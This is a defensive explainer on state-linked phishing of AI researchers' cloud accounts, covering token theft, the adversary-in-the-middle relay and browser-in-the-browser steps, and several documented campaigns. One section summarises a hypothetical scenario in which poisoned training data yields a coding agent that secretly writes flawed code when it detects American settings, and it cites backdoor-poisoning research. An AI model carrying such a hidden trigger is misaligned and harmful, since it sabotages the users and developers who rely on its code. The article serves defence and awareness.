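# State-linked social engineering against AI researchers' cloud accounts, and how to defend against it

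## How cloud sign-in works and what a researcher's account can reach

State-linked social engineering against AI researchers is a form of espionage. A hacking group that investigators connect to a government deceives a researcher or policy expert into giving up access to an online account. Social engineering means deceiving a person into granting access or information, instead of breaking a technical control. It is usually spear phishing, a deceptive message written for one person or a few, using facts about them. The targets are mostly cloud accounts, meaning mail, documents and computing hosted on the servers of Microsoft, Google or another provider. Anyone who satisfies the provider's checks, whether or not they own the account, can open it from any browser.

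Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) reports that a "China-aligned" group, which the mail-security company tracks as TA419, ran several phishing campaigns in July 2026 under the names of prominent people. The targets were AI policy experts in the United States, and the group wanted their cloud accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). Press coverage identifies people who received the messages but nobody who lost an account to them.

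### An ordinary sign-in, in order

Suppose an analyst at a think tank wants to open a shared folder. The service that stores the folder normally does not check her password. It leaves that to an identity provider, a service that checks who a user is and vouches for them to other services. Microsoft Entra ID, Google and Okta are common ones. NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US standards agency, sets out the exchange between the two. In everyday terms it runs like this:

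1. The analyst opens the folder. The service finds no current session for her browser and sends the browser to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider asks for her password and then for a second proof, such as a code from an app on her phone. This is multi-factor authentication (MFA).
3. The identity provider writes a signed statement that she has authenticated, which NIST calls an assertion, and passes it to the service.
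4. The service checks the assertion and opens a session. Her browser receives a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps her signed in.
5. With every later click the browser presents the cookie, and the service accepts the request on the cookie alone.

Step 5 exists for convenience, but it also has a security purpose. NIST's *Session Management* describes sessions as preferable to repeated password prompts because people who face constant prompts look for workarounds. The drawback is that the service now identifies the person by a random secret. Unless the service adds a cryptographic check, that secret is a bearer token, which means the service accepts it from anyone who presents it.

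The identity provider has also opened its own session in the same browser. When the analyst opens a second service that trusts the same provider, the provider can use that session to issue a new assertion without asking her for anything. An attacker who steals the provider session can therefore reach far more than one who steals a session at a single service. NIST points out that signing out of the identity provider does not sign the user out of the services, or vice versa.

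Programs such as mail clients and calendar apps use tokens, and each token is a digital pass that lets a program use a service for the user until it expires or someone revokes it. Microsoft divides its tokens into two kinds. Access tokens open a particular application and expire quickly. Sign-in tokens, also called refresh tokens, keep the user signed in, and programs exchange them for new access tokens.

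| Item | What it opens | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Primary refresh token | New access tokens for any service the user may reach | 90 days, restarting at each use |
| Refresh token | New access tokens within a narrower scope | 90 days, restarting at each use |
| Access token | One service | 60 to 90 minutes |
| Application cookie | One web application | Set by the application |

Microsoft gives an exception to the access-token figure, a default of two hours for clients such as Teams in organisations that do not use conditional access. Conditional access is the set of rules by which an identity provider allows or refuses a sign-in according to device, place, application or risk. The 90-day figure for refresh tokens matters more to a defender because the clock restarts at each use. A thief who keeps using a refresh token can keep it valid until someone revokes it.

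### What a stolen session is worth

An attacker who obtains the session needs neither the password nor the second proof. Microsoft's guidance for incident responders defines token theft as an attacker replaying a token that the provider issued to a user, and so gaining access even though that user completed MFA. The sign-in itself worked correctly, since the right person authenticated at step 2, but the attacker obtained the resulting token afterwards.

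An attacker can steal a session cookie or token in several ways. Malware on the victim's laptop can copy it from the browser or from memory. An adversary-in-the-middle (AitM) relay, the method TA419 used, is a fake sign-in page that passes the victim's entries to the real service and keeps the session cookie the service returns. A passkey, a cryptographic sign-in key that works only on the website it was created for, defeats the fake page but cannot stop malware from copying a cookie later.

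Microsoft reports that over 99% of the attacks it sees are password-based. It also cites its 2024 estimate of 39,000 token-theft incidents a day and a 146% rise in AitM phishing over a year. Those numbers cover every kind of customer and attacker, so they are a poor guide to how a patient group would target one think-tank analyst, particularly if her employer already requires MFA. A stolen password is then close to useless on its own, and the session becomes the obvious target. Microsoft expects attackers to make the same shift toward sessions as its customers adopt stronger sign-in.

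### What the account opens

The same sign-in sequence protects very different things depending on whose account it is. The descriptions below cover what each type of account typically reaches, and a particular person's account may reach more or less.

Policy experts' accounts hold mail, drafts and contacts, though few of these experts have any route to an AI company's training systems. A draft report on export controls reveals its argument, and sometimes a government's thinking, before publication. The correspondence around it shows which officials ask for advice and what worries them. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in TA419's recent campaign, including people working on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Proofpoint saw the choice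 of targets as a sign of interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

Academics hold unpublished results, other people's manuscripts under review, and logins to shared computing clusters. They tend to mix personal and university accounts, for instance keeping a co-authored draft in a personal Google account because the co-author works elsewhere. The university's security staff cannot set sign-in rules for that account or see its logs if someone else opens it.

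**Engineers at AI companies** may have access to source code, experiment data, internal discussions and large amounts of rented computing power. Some also have direct or indirect access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. Control of an engineer's email session alone does not normally give an attacker access to the weights. How much further the attacker could get depends on the developer's internal controls.

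The categories overlap. Reuters identified one recipient of TA419's messages as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He is both a policy expert and an academic. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* describes an earlier campaign in which a China-linked group that Proofpoint labels UNK_SweetSpecter targeted people in academia, government and private AI firms, including OpenAI employees. The list of services that accept an account's sign-in is a better guide to its exposure than its owner's job title.

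### Why a mailbox is enough

Attackers' behaviour suggests that the loss of a policy analyst's mailbox can be serious, even if the account is far from any model weights. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, assessed in *Tall Tales* (2026) that one China-linked group probably does nothing except gain initial access to email-based accounts. A group would be unlikely to specialise in this if nobody had a use for the mailboxes. The law firm Paul Hastings cites the 2023 Storm-0558 incident, in which China-linked actors abused cloud tokens and read senior US officials' email.

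The most direct use of a compromised account is to read what it contains. Lynne Parker, a former White House science official whose name TA419 borrowed, told Reuters that an attempt to learn people's AI policy plans would not be surprising given the competition between the United States and China. The House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party made a similar argument about trade in September 2025. It said attackers sought information during trade talks to influence US policy deliberations and negotiating strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign Impersonates US Congressman*. This is the committee's interpretation of the motive, and the committee is a party to the dispute.

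An attacker who can read a researcher's mailbox can also take over other accounts, because many services reset forgotten passwords by emailing a link. The attacker can request the link, use it and delete the message. Services are less exposed if they use the employer's identity provider for sign-in or require a second proof of identity before a reset. The weak spots are accounts that people don't think of as work accounts, such as a conference submission site, a personal file store or an old code-hosting login.

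An attacker who gets into a researcher's account can also use it to target colleagues, so the researcher may be worth attacking even if the mailbox holds nothing secret. The emails that the House committee complained of went to "trusted counterparts" of its chairman, John Moolenaar, in his name, and tried to get them to open malicious files and links. Recipients can catch an impostor writing from outside by checking the address, but an attacker inside a real mailbox sends from the real address and can reply to an existing thread, in the owner's style, about a document that both sides know exists. Paul Hastings describes a related pattern in which the North Korean group Kimsuky posed as reporters to think tanks and academics and took credentials that were later used for wider espionage.

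### Tampering as well as theft: a scenario

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines the danger that an intruder might change a model without anyone noticing, whereas discussion of AI companies' security tends to centre on stolen weights. It opens with a hypothetical scenario set in late 2028, in which AI agents write roughly 95% of new code at leading US technology companies.

In the scenario, Chinese intelligence operatives send spear-phishing messages to employees of a leading AI company and obtain the credentials of several engineers who work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and code. The operatives use these credentials to study how the company filters its training data. They then flood public code repositories with material designed to pass the filters, which is included in the company's next training run. The resulting coding agent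 writes subtly flawed software only when it detects signs of an American setting. The company discovers this nine months after the agent enters wide use.

The operatives use the engineers' accounts to learn about the filters, then spread poisoned data through public websites that anyone can write to. Because they never touch the weights, controls that guard only the weight files would miss the whole operation.

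This sequence has not happened as a whole, and some parts of it are better supported than others. For the poisoning step, Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic researchers who found that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also cite a lone security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 put text into public repositories that then affected the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Neither case involved a phished engineer, and Pliny's suggests that a crude version of the attack needs no inside access. Stolen credentials would matter for the harder version, in which the poisoned data has to get past filters built to catch it. The scenario is therefore a reason to treat an engineer's read-only access to data pipelines as sensitive, but it is not evidence that anyone has used such access in this way.

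### What "state-linked" means

A state-linked actor is a hacking group that investigators judge to work for, with or in the interest of a government. Headlines tend to make the link sound stronger. Proofpoint calls TA419 "China-aligned", a term that doesn't place the group inside any agency, while the Help Net Security headline uses "Chinese spies".

Attribution to a state usually rests on circumstantial evidence. The Straits Times reported that Proofpoint based its attribution of TA419's activity on the types of malware the group used, the internet infrastructure behind the attacks, and targets that match Chinese intelligence priorities. Any one of these could mislead, since groups share malware and rent servers, and more than one party might want an export-control expert's email. Together they make a better case, though outsiders can check only the data the company publishes. Infosecurity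 Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* calls Proofpoint's research the first public report on TA419, so for now the attribution rests largely on one company's work. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

In 2025 an attacker posing as a State Department employee persuaded Keir Giles, a British researcher on Russia, to hand over an app-specific password, which is a separate password for programs that cannot handle MFA. The compromise was confirmed, though Giles is a policy researcher who does not work on AI. Google attributed the attack to the Russian government based on similar activity it had seen before. Reuters was more cautious, headlining its report *Suspected Russian hackers used new tactic against UK researcher*.

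Even when an attack is correctly attributed to a state, government officers may not have carried it out themselves. The activity Citizen Lab studied focused narrowly on gaining access to email. Citizen Lab thinks this may mean the work was contracted out within a Chinese system that uses civilian companies, with other groups handling surveillance and harassment.

Group names add a further difficulty because each investigator sees different evidence, such as its own customers' mail or cloud logs, and labels the cluster of activity that seems to belong together. Two firms' clusters may overlap without matching exactly, which is one reason they keep separate labels. *China-linked APT41 targets government, think tanks, and academics tied to US-China trade* (Paganini, 2025) lists sixteen other names for APT41 and describes its government connection only as "possible ties". Proofpoint calls the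 group TA415, and *Chinese cyber group targets US policy bodies during trade talks* (Hipolito, 2025) adds that others track it as Brass Typhoon or Wicked Panda. TA419, despite the similar name, is a separate entry in Proofpoint's catalogue. Comparing the dates, the domains and the people the attackers impersonated can help show whether two reports describe the same campaign.

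## Judging who is at risk: the documented campaigns

Five campaigns since 2023 are the most useful public evidence of whether a state-linked actor is likely to target a particular AI researcher. Only two singled people out for their work on AI. UNK_SweetSpecter wrote to people connected with a US AI developer in 2024, and TA419 wrote to AI policy experts in 2026. The other three are relevant because their targets had something in common with AI researchers. For example, TA415 posed as the US-China Business Council and the House committee's chairman to reach specialists in US-China economic policy, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone who writes about chip export controls belongs to much the same professional community.

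| Campaign | Suspected sponsor | Targets | Method | Apparently sought | Confirmed compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508, September 2023 to November 2025 | China | Medical, academic and military research institutions in North America | Break-in at research servers, then stolen passwords | Defence, technology (including AI) and medical research | Yes, several institutions in the US and Canada |
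| UNK_SweetSpecter, May 2024 | China, on thin evidence | Fewer than ten people connected with one US AI organisation | Email attachment carrying malware | Non-public information about generative AI | None; OpenAI says the attempts on its staff failed |
| Educated Manticore, June 2025 | Iran | Israeli computer science professors, security experts and journalists | Email and WhatsApp conversations leading to fake Google sign-in pages | Access to personal accounts | Some journalists' accounts, no academic's |
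| TA415, July and August 2025 | China | US government, think tanks and academics working on US-China relations | Spear phishing under borrowed names | Information on US-China economic policy | None publicly confirmed |
| TA419, February and July 2026 | China | AI policy experts in the US, fewer than ten in the latest campaign | Email conversations leading to an AitM relay | Cloud accounts and insight into US AI policy | None publicly confirmed |

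### The 2024 attempts on OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 someone with a free email account wrote to a handful of people about problems with an AI tool and attached a zip archive. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* attributes the messages to UNK_SweetSpecter. Proofpoint uses the prefix "UNK" for a cluster of activity it has not yet seen enough of to give a permanent number.

The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support. A recipient who opened the file inside the archive would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. Hidden code would also have installed SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan (malware that lets an outsider control the computer). It can record keystrokes, take screenshots, run commands and copy out files.

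This campaign delivered malware and did not use a fake login page. A passkey would not have stopped it, because recipients were not asked to sign in. Only the mail filter, the computer's own defences, or the recipient not opening the attachment could have prevented the attack. An organisation that has prepared its staff only for TA419's method is still vulnerable to this one.

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to a single leading US AI organisation. This fits the mix of academic, government and company targets mentioned earlier if some recipients worked at universities or in government while also having ties to the organisation, though Proofpoint does not say so. Academics who advise or collaborate with an AI developer may therefore be targeted as well as its employees. The sender also asked to be connected to "technical personnel",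 so the operators may have targeted some recipients mainly to reach engineers.

Proofpoint did not name the organisation, and neither did Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024), which covered the findings that month. In October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) disclosed attempts against the company's own employees. The attachment it describes has the same file name as the one in Proofpoint's list of evidence, and its picture of the email came from Proofpoint, so the two companies are almost certainly describing the same campaign.

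In May, an outside source whose security team had spotted the emails alerted OpenAI. The emails had gone to both the corporate and personal addresses of some employees. OpenAI's security team contacted the people it believed the group had targeted, and concluded that existing controls had kept the messages out of their corporate inboxes. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls the phishing of both kinds of address unsuccessful, but gives no explanation for the personal addresses, which a company's mail filter does not protect.

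OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure. Their users had asked which themes would interest government employees, how to name attachments so filters would not block them, and how to vary a job recruitment message. OpenAI judged that the answers gave the operators only what they could have found elsewhere. The requests suggest that AI staff were one target among several for this group, whose earlier known targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia.

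The evidence for a Chinese link is mostly linguistic. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research arm, first described SugarGh0st in November 2023. It found two decoy documents last edited under names in Simplified Chinese, and noted that Chinese groups had used Gh0st RAT, the malware SugarGh0st is based on, since at least 2008. Proofpoint confirmed the language traces in earlier campaigns but added no further evidence. It thought the operators probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but would not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

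Proofpoint also pointed to the campaign's timing, because Reuters reported on 8 May 2024 that the US government was moving to limit Chinese access to generative AI. But according to Proofpoint's own list, it first saw the attachment that same day, which leaves almost no time for the news to have prompted the campaign. The timing is at least as consistent with a longer-standing interest in American AI.

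Almost all the recipients' email addresses in the few SugarGh0st campaigns Proofpoint had seen appeared to be publicly available, so the operators did not need inside knowledge to find their targets. Decoys collected by Cisco Talos included a conference registration form and the abstract of a research paper, which are ordinary things for an academic to receive.

### Iranian phishing of Israeli computer scientists

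In mid-June 2025, after war broke out between Iran and Israel, strangers began writing to prominent computer science and security academics at leading Israeli universities. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) attributes the approaches to a group that the Israeli security company believes works for the intelligence organisation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Other investigators track overlapping activity as APT42 or Charming Kitten.

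The strangers used email or WhatsApp and claimed to work for cybersecurity companies. Their first message never contained a link. They answered quickly and persuasively, steered the conversation toward an online meeting, and asked for the target's email address, which then appeared already filled in on a fake Google sign-in page. The page sent whatever the target typed straight to the operators, who could use the password and MFA code to complete the real sign-in. It had screens for codes sent by text message, codes from an authenticator app, and yes-or-no prompts on a phone, so switching between these methods would not have helped.

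The page also transmitted each keystroke as the person typed it. A professor who entered a password but grew suspicious and closed the window before submitting it had still given the password away and needed to change it.

One WhatsApp message proposed meeting in person in Tel Aviv. Check Point Research thinks this may have been meant to make an online meeting seem easier by comparison. But given the history of Iranian operations, it did not rule out that the campaign extended beyond the internet. People with a similar profile should report such an invitation to their institution as a possible physical threat as well as suspected phishing.

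Check Point cites reported cases in which this long-running operation compromised Israeli journalists' accounts. It also documents approaches to academics, at least one of whom refused to use the link, but no compromised academic accounts. It does not claim that the operators were after AI research. The targets were well-known experts in computing and security in a country at war with the suspected sponsor, which seems to have been enough to make them targets. Check Point's *Educated Manticore Reemerges* adds that the group has previously posed as international media, including The Washington Post and The Economist, so its operations have extended beyond Israel. So far, the evidence on computer scientists concerns only Israelis.

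### UNC6508 and the way in through research servers

A researcher can lose mail without having answered any message at all. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, describe Google's investigation of UNC6508, a group that entered research institutions through REDCap, web software for surveys and study databases that is common in North American medical research. At one medical research institution the intrusion ran as follows:

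1. In September 2023 the group gained control of the REDCap server. Google could not confirm how, though it saw the group probing other institutions' servers for outdated versions that administrators had left running beside the current one.
2. Three months later the group installed malware that recorded usernames and passwords as people signed in. The malware copied itself into each new version of the software, so upgrades did not remove it.
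3. More than a year after the break-in, the group used recorded credentials to open an administrator account. This worked because the credentials for the two systems overlapped.
4. As administrator, the group added a rule to the institution's mail system. The rule silently copied any message containing certain words or addresses to a Gmail account that the group controlled.

Activity at this institution continued until November 2025. A mail-copying rule of this kind applies by default to everyone in an organisational unit, so the group could collect a researcher's mail without attacking that researcher. The rule matched both incoming and outgoing messages, so an AI researcher at another university who wrote to a colleague there could have had the exchange copied too. The group signed in to the administrator account from US internet addresses, so an alarm for foreign sign-ins would not have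 gone off.

Accounts differ on how far this campaign was about AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, which summarises a later Google report, describes the campaign as specifically targeting proprietary AI research. Whitsell and colleagues support a weaker claim. They list AI as one interest alongside military operations, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and medicine, and most of the search terms concerned defence and technology in general. The compromises are not in doubt, because Google found the group's malware at several organisations in the United States and Canada and notified them.

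Teaching people to recognise deceptive messages would not have prevented any of this. MFA on administrator accounts and a different password for each system would have made step 3 much harder. Governments and criminals both carry out such thefts. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that extortion gangs stole models, prompts and source code from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them.

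### Fewer than ten targets, 7.6 billion emails

Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets in each of two campaigns, the UNK_SweetSpecter campaign and TA419's latest one. By comparison, Microsoft detected about 7.6 billion email phishing threats in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly 970 a second. The comparison shows only scale, because Proofpoint counted people and Microsoft counted detections, and TA419's July messages fell just outside the quarter.

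Many warning systems depend on repetition. On 1 June 2026, an automated fraud campaign reached more than 67,000 users at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Providers can compare thousands of near-identical messages in a campaign that large, and a block made in the first minutes protects most of the later targets. When attackers send individually written messages to fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, each organisation may see only one or two. A rule that requires the same sender or link to appear in many mailboxes never triggers, and there may be no earlier victim whose report could warn the next target.

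Reports that rank threats by volume have the same weakness, since they put a campaign like TA419's at the bottom however much damage a single success would do. A security team protecting AI researchers should manually investigate even a single odd invitation to one person, and ask peers at other institutions whether they have received something similar. OpenAI learned of the 2024 attempts this way, from another organization's security team.

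The small numbers also make it hard to estimate how often such attacks happen. An estimate would need the size of the group at risk and the share of attempts that investigators see, and nobody has published either. Suppose Proofpoint counted nine targets in a campaign. The true number would be 18 if it saw half of them and 450 if it saw one in fifty.

An average risk would be misleading in any case, because these attackers choose specific targets. A yearly risk of one in a thousand across all AI researchers could mean almost no risk for most of them and a serious risk for the few dozen who advise governments on export controls. Two AI-specific campaigns, one in 2024 and one in 2026, are also too few to show whether attacks are becoming more or less common. More reports might reflect more attacks, or only more investigators looking for them.

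### What the public record leaves out

A security company mainly sees attacks on its own customers. Citizen Lab found one China-linked group reusing the same web domains and impersonating the same people against different communities, and learned that Proofpoint had seen the same infrastructure used against other victims. This shows how two investigators can each see a different part of one campaign, though the activity was not aimed at AI researchers. Investigators may all miss an attack on an academic who uses a personal account that no security company monitors.

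Victims seldom disclose these attacks. OpenAI took about five months to identify itself as a target, and the attack it reported had failed. Proofpoint declined to name TA419's targets, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, and Google does not name the institutions that UNC6508 entered. Keir Giles, the Russia specialist who lost an app-specific password, is unusual in being publicly identified. AI companies have a further reason for silence. Anthropic said in Reuters' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) that it limits what it tells the public about its security controls to avoid helping attackers.

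The gap probably biases the record toward attempts that looked suspicious, because people don't report what they don't notice. UNC6508 stayed undetected for more than a year at institutions with large budgets and professional IT staff. "None publicly confirmed" in the table could therefore mean either that no compromise occurred or that nobody has found or disclosed one.

Proofpoint used TA419's choice of targets as evidence for attribution, which also makes the reasoning partly circular. If investigators link an attack to China partly because China wants to know about AI policy, the attack cannot then be independent proof that China wants to know. Whitsell and colleagues attribute the REDCap intrusions "with high confidence" to UNC6508, meaning that a single cluster carried them out. Their further attribution of the cluster to the Chinese state relies on how well its interests match past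 Chinese espionage. Beijing denies cyberespionage in general terms, so outsiders have no specific claim to check against the evidence, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately answer Reuters about TA419.

A researcher can decide how to protect an account without resolving most questions about who is behind an attack, because a fake sign-in page does the same damage whoever runs it.

### An exposure checklist

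No public data would justify a numerical risk score. The first two questions below are mainly about how likely an approach is, and the rest are about how much harm a successful one would do. Anyone with a public role in one of the listed subjects should expect such a message at some point, even if their other answers are reassuring.

- Public role: does the person publish, testify, speak or advise under their own name, with an email address that a stranger can find? A current government post is not necessary. Former officials, professors and company support contacts all appear among the known or likely targets.
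- Subject: does the work touch AI regulation, export controls, national AI strategy, military uses of AI or unreleased models? Neighbouring fields count as well. TA419 pursued specialists in defence, energy and foreign policy before it turned to AI, and Proofpoint told ITPro that it sees the AI targets as an extension of that remit. It also regularly sees China-aligned groups target the semiconductor and rare-earth industries.
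- Access: could the account open unpublished results, source code, training data or model weights? Administrators of a mail system or a shared research server belong in this group even if they do no AI research, because one of their passwords can expose everyone else's mail.
- Contacts: does the person correspond with officials, with engineers at AI companies, or with others who would answer yes to the questions above? A well-known name is also worth borrowing, so prominent researchers should expect attackers to write to their colleagues as them.
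- Personal accounts: do drafts, work correspondence or password resets pass through a private mailbox? UNK_SweetSpecter wrote to OpenAI employees' personal addresses as well as their corporate ones. The employer's controls do not reach such a mailbox, so the owner has to secure it personally.

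## A documented attack step by step: TA419 and the AI policy experts

Since at least April 2025, TA419 has tried to steal the sign-in details of people at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan, according to *La política de IA de EEUU, en la mira* in the business newspaper El Cronista. Its 2026 campaigns used the same approach against a new group, AI policy experts. These campaigns are a useful example because investigators have described each step, from a polite first email to a fake page built to steal a login session.

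### The approaches of February and July

In February 2026 an AI policy analyst at a US think tank received an email from someone posing as a senior employee of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude". People in the field were debating the US military's use of Claude at the time, so an analyst might well have expected such a request. TA419 needed only the employee's name for the impersonation, and no published account suggests that the group had breached Anthropic's systems.

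Proofpoint dates the next campaigns to July. From 8 July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, formerly the second-ranking official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and later Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Some messages invited the recipient to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee". Others asked for a contribution to a fictitious Senate Foreign Relations Committee report on AI export controls and supply chains.

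Policy experts regularly get requests like these, often from people they have never met. Parker is real, she did hold the post, and she could plausibly be setting up a committee. Looking her up would have confirmed her background without showing whether she had written the email.

The first messages contained no malicious link. Proofpoint called them "benign conversation starter emails", meant to build rapport and get a reply (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). From a reply, the operators learned that the address worked and that its owner was interested. Their next message then arrived in a conversation the target had chosen to join.

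Replying does not by itself expose an account. Someone who answered and then stopped gave the group whatever the reply contained, but no credential.

### From the reply to the sign-in window

Targets who replied received a shortened web address, which hides its destination until someone follows it. The message presented it as a link to more information. Help Net Security describes what happened after a click:

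1. The link led to a site that the group controlled. The target saw a loading screen that imitated OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Behind the screen the site ran Cloudflare Turnstile, a common check that tells human visitors from automated programs.
2. The browser moved on to a second site, which showed what looked like a shared OneDrive folder with several documents in it.
3. Clicking a document, or the prompt to sign in, opened what looked like a separate Chrome window containing a Microsoft sign-in form.

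The human check can help an attacker hide the phishing page from mail-security products, which often open links automatically to see where they lead. Elastic Security Labs' *Detecting Tycoon 2FA AiTM attacks across Entra ID and Google Workspace* describes similar screening in Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit sold as a service to criminals. That kit also sends visitors from the networks of large hosting companies to a harmless decoy site, since they are likely to be investigators.

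The imitation folder makes the request for a password seem reasonable. People often have to sign in to open genuine shared folders, particularly when an earlier session has expired, and the target has been told to expect documents.

### How the relay works

An older kind of phishing page records a password for later use. Microsoft calls the adversary-in-the-middle technique an evolution of this. The victim signs in to the real service through the attacker's relay, which passes information between them. The table shows the attack on a victim who uses a password and a one-time code.

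| Stage | What the victim sees | What the relay does | What reaches Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the form | A Microsoft sign-in form | Fetches the real sign-in process and displays it | The start of an ordinary sign-in |
| Password | The form accepts the password | Copies the password and forwards it | The correct password |
| Request for a second proof | The usual request for a code | Passes Microsoft's request to the victim | Nothing new, while Microsoft waits for the code |
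| One-time code | The code works | Forwards the code immediately | A correct code, still within its time limit |
| "Keep me signed in" | Possibly nothing, since the kit can answer | Accepts the offer | A request for a longer session |
| End of the sign-in | A sign-in that seems to have worked | Keeps the session cookie | Nothing more: Microsoft has opened a session |

Microsoft receives the correct password, which brings the attacker to the second check, and then the correct code, which completes it. A cautious person who tests the page with a false password won't expose the relay, because Microsoft rejects the password and the relay can show the victim that genuine rejection. The test used to expose phishing pages that accepted any password.

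One-time codes protect well against a thief who tries a stolen password the next day. Each code works only once and expires quickly, but the relay needs it only once, within seconds, and TA419's kit submits codes automatically. The code also doesn't show which website the victim typed it into, so Microsoft can confirm that it is correct but not that it came directly from the account's owner. A passkey's response is tied to the website, which is why Proofpoint recommends passkeys to organisations that TA419 is likely to target.

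Help Net Security adds that the attack would also pass conditional access checks. A rule that requires MFA, for example, would be satisfied because the victim really does complete MFA. But a rule that requires the device itself to prove its identity is much harder to satisfy through a relay, so some conditional access rules can still help against attacks like TA419's.

The session cookie is more useful to the attacker than anything the victim types, because Microsoft issues it only after the victim passes both checks, and anyone who holds it can skip them. El Cronista reports that the page targeted Microsoft 365 and Entra ID, so a stolen session could open other services as well as the mailbox. The session lasts longer if the victim accepts the "Keep me signed in" offer, and Microsoft warns that resetting the password alone is not an effective remedy after this kind of attack.

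TA419 also added its own module to the kit. It reports the victim's progress and gives the operators a live view of the session. If a victim hesitated when asked for a code, the operators could notice and send an encouraging message, although nobody has reported that they did so.

Ordinary criminals use most of the same tools. Elastic Security Labs reports that the Tycoon 2FA phishing kit accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked at the kit's peak, and reached more than 500,000 organisations a month. Microsoft, Europol and several partners seized over 300 of its domains in March 2026, but its operators adapted within weeks. A small research institute would face the same relay from criminals even if it considered TA419 a problem for intelligence agencies. TA419 differed mainly in the effort it put into choosing people, names and subjects.

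### Why the address bar did not help

People learn to check the address bar before typing a password. This is sound advice because the browser writes the address, and a web page cannot replace it with another site's. But a page can display anything within its own area, including a picture of a second browser window.

This is a browser-in-the-browser window. Many genuine services open a small separate window for signing in, with its own title bar and address bar, so users expect to see one. The attacker draws an imitation with the same parts and can make its address bar show a correct Microsoft address. Carefully reading that address may therefore make someone more confident that the window is genuine than if they had never looked.

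TA419 built its version with a modified copy of Frameless BitB, a free, open-source tool. According to ITPro, the fake Microsoft window lay on top of a page made to look like a OneDrive document-sharing site. The fake window hides the true address from the victim, while the relay gets past the password and MFA checks. An attacker can use either without the other.

The address bar at the top of the real browser window still shows where the page comes from, but in this campaign the address might not have looked alarming. TA419 usually gives its phishing sites names that suggest file sharing or cloud services, so a hurried reader expecting a shared folder could accept one.

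A better test on a laptop is to try dragging the sign-in window beyond the edge of the browser, because a fake window drawn inside the page cannot leave it. A mismatched style can also reveal a fake, such as a Chrome-style window inside Safari or Firefox. Neither test works well on a phone, where sign-in pages normally fill the screen. A password manager compares the page's true address with the stored one, so its failure to offer a saved password is another warning. The owner loses this protection by copying the password across by hand.

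These tests all depend on the target remembering to use them while a well-known person seems to be waiting for comments on a draft. They are a reasonable second line of defence for people who cannot yet use a passkey.

### Who received the messages, and how one of them noticed

*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reports that the recent campaign targeted fewer than ten people, who worked at think tanks and universities and in the legal sector. Greig's headline refers to attacks on AI firms, but the recipients he describes also worked at universities, think tanks and law firms. The 2026 campaigns therefore show TA419 targeting policy experts, some of them academics, but do not show it targeting engineers at AI companies.

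Alex Engler, now at the University of Pennsylvania, is the only recipient reporters have identified. He spoke to Reuters on 30 September, and the Utah broadcaster KSL carried the story. An email that appeared to come from Parker had invited him to join a new AI policy project. It "felt slightly, nebulously off", he said. He asked other people in the field about it and realised the sender was an impostor.

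Engler cited a vague feeling rather than a misspelt address. His account mentions no link, which fits the harmless first message that Proofpoint describes. He exposed the impostor only because he acted on that feeling and asked people who did not rely on the email for their information. Parker told Reuters that Engler was one of two people who received suspicious messages in her name in early July.

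His case can't show how convincing the messages were in general, because he had worked in the White House and knew people in the field he could ask about the invitation. A junior analyst, pleased to hear from a former senior official, might have been slower to doubt it and more embarrassed to raise it with colleagues.

### The evidence for a Chinese link

Proofpoint's three grounds for linking TA419 to China, its malware, infrastructure and targets, differ in strength.

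The malware is the hardest part to connect to the AI campaigns. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, writes that some of the later messages carried infected files. Help Net Security and El Cronista, which follow the attack in more detail, describe only links to the fake sign-in page. Stan also gets Crebo-Rediker's first name wrong, so the more detailed accounts are probably more reliable. The malware that Proofpoint used for attribution may come from the group's other operations. Anyone who opened a file from one of these senders should still have the computer examined, because securing the account would not remove malware.

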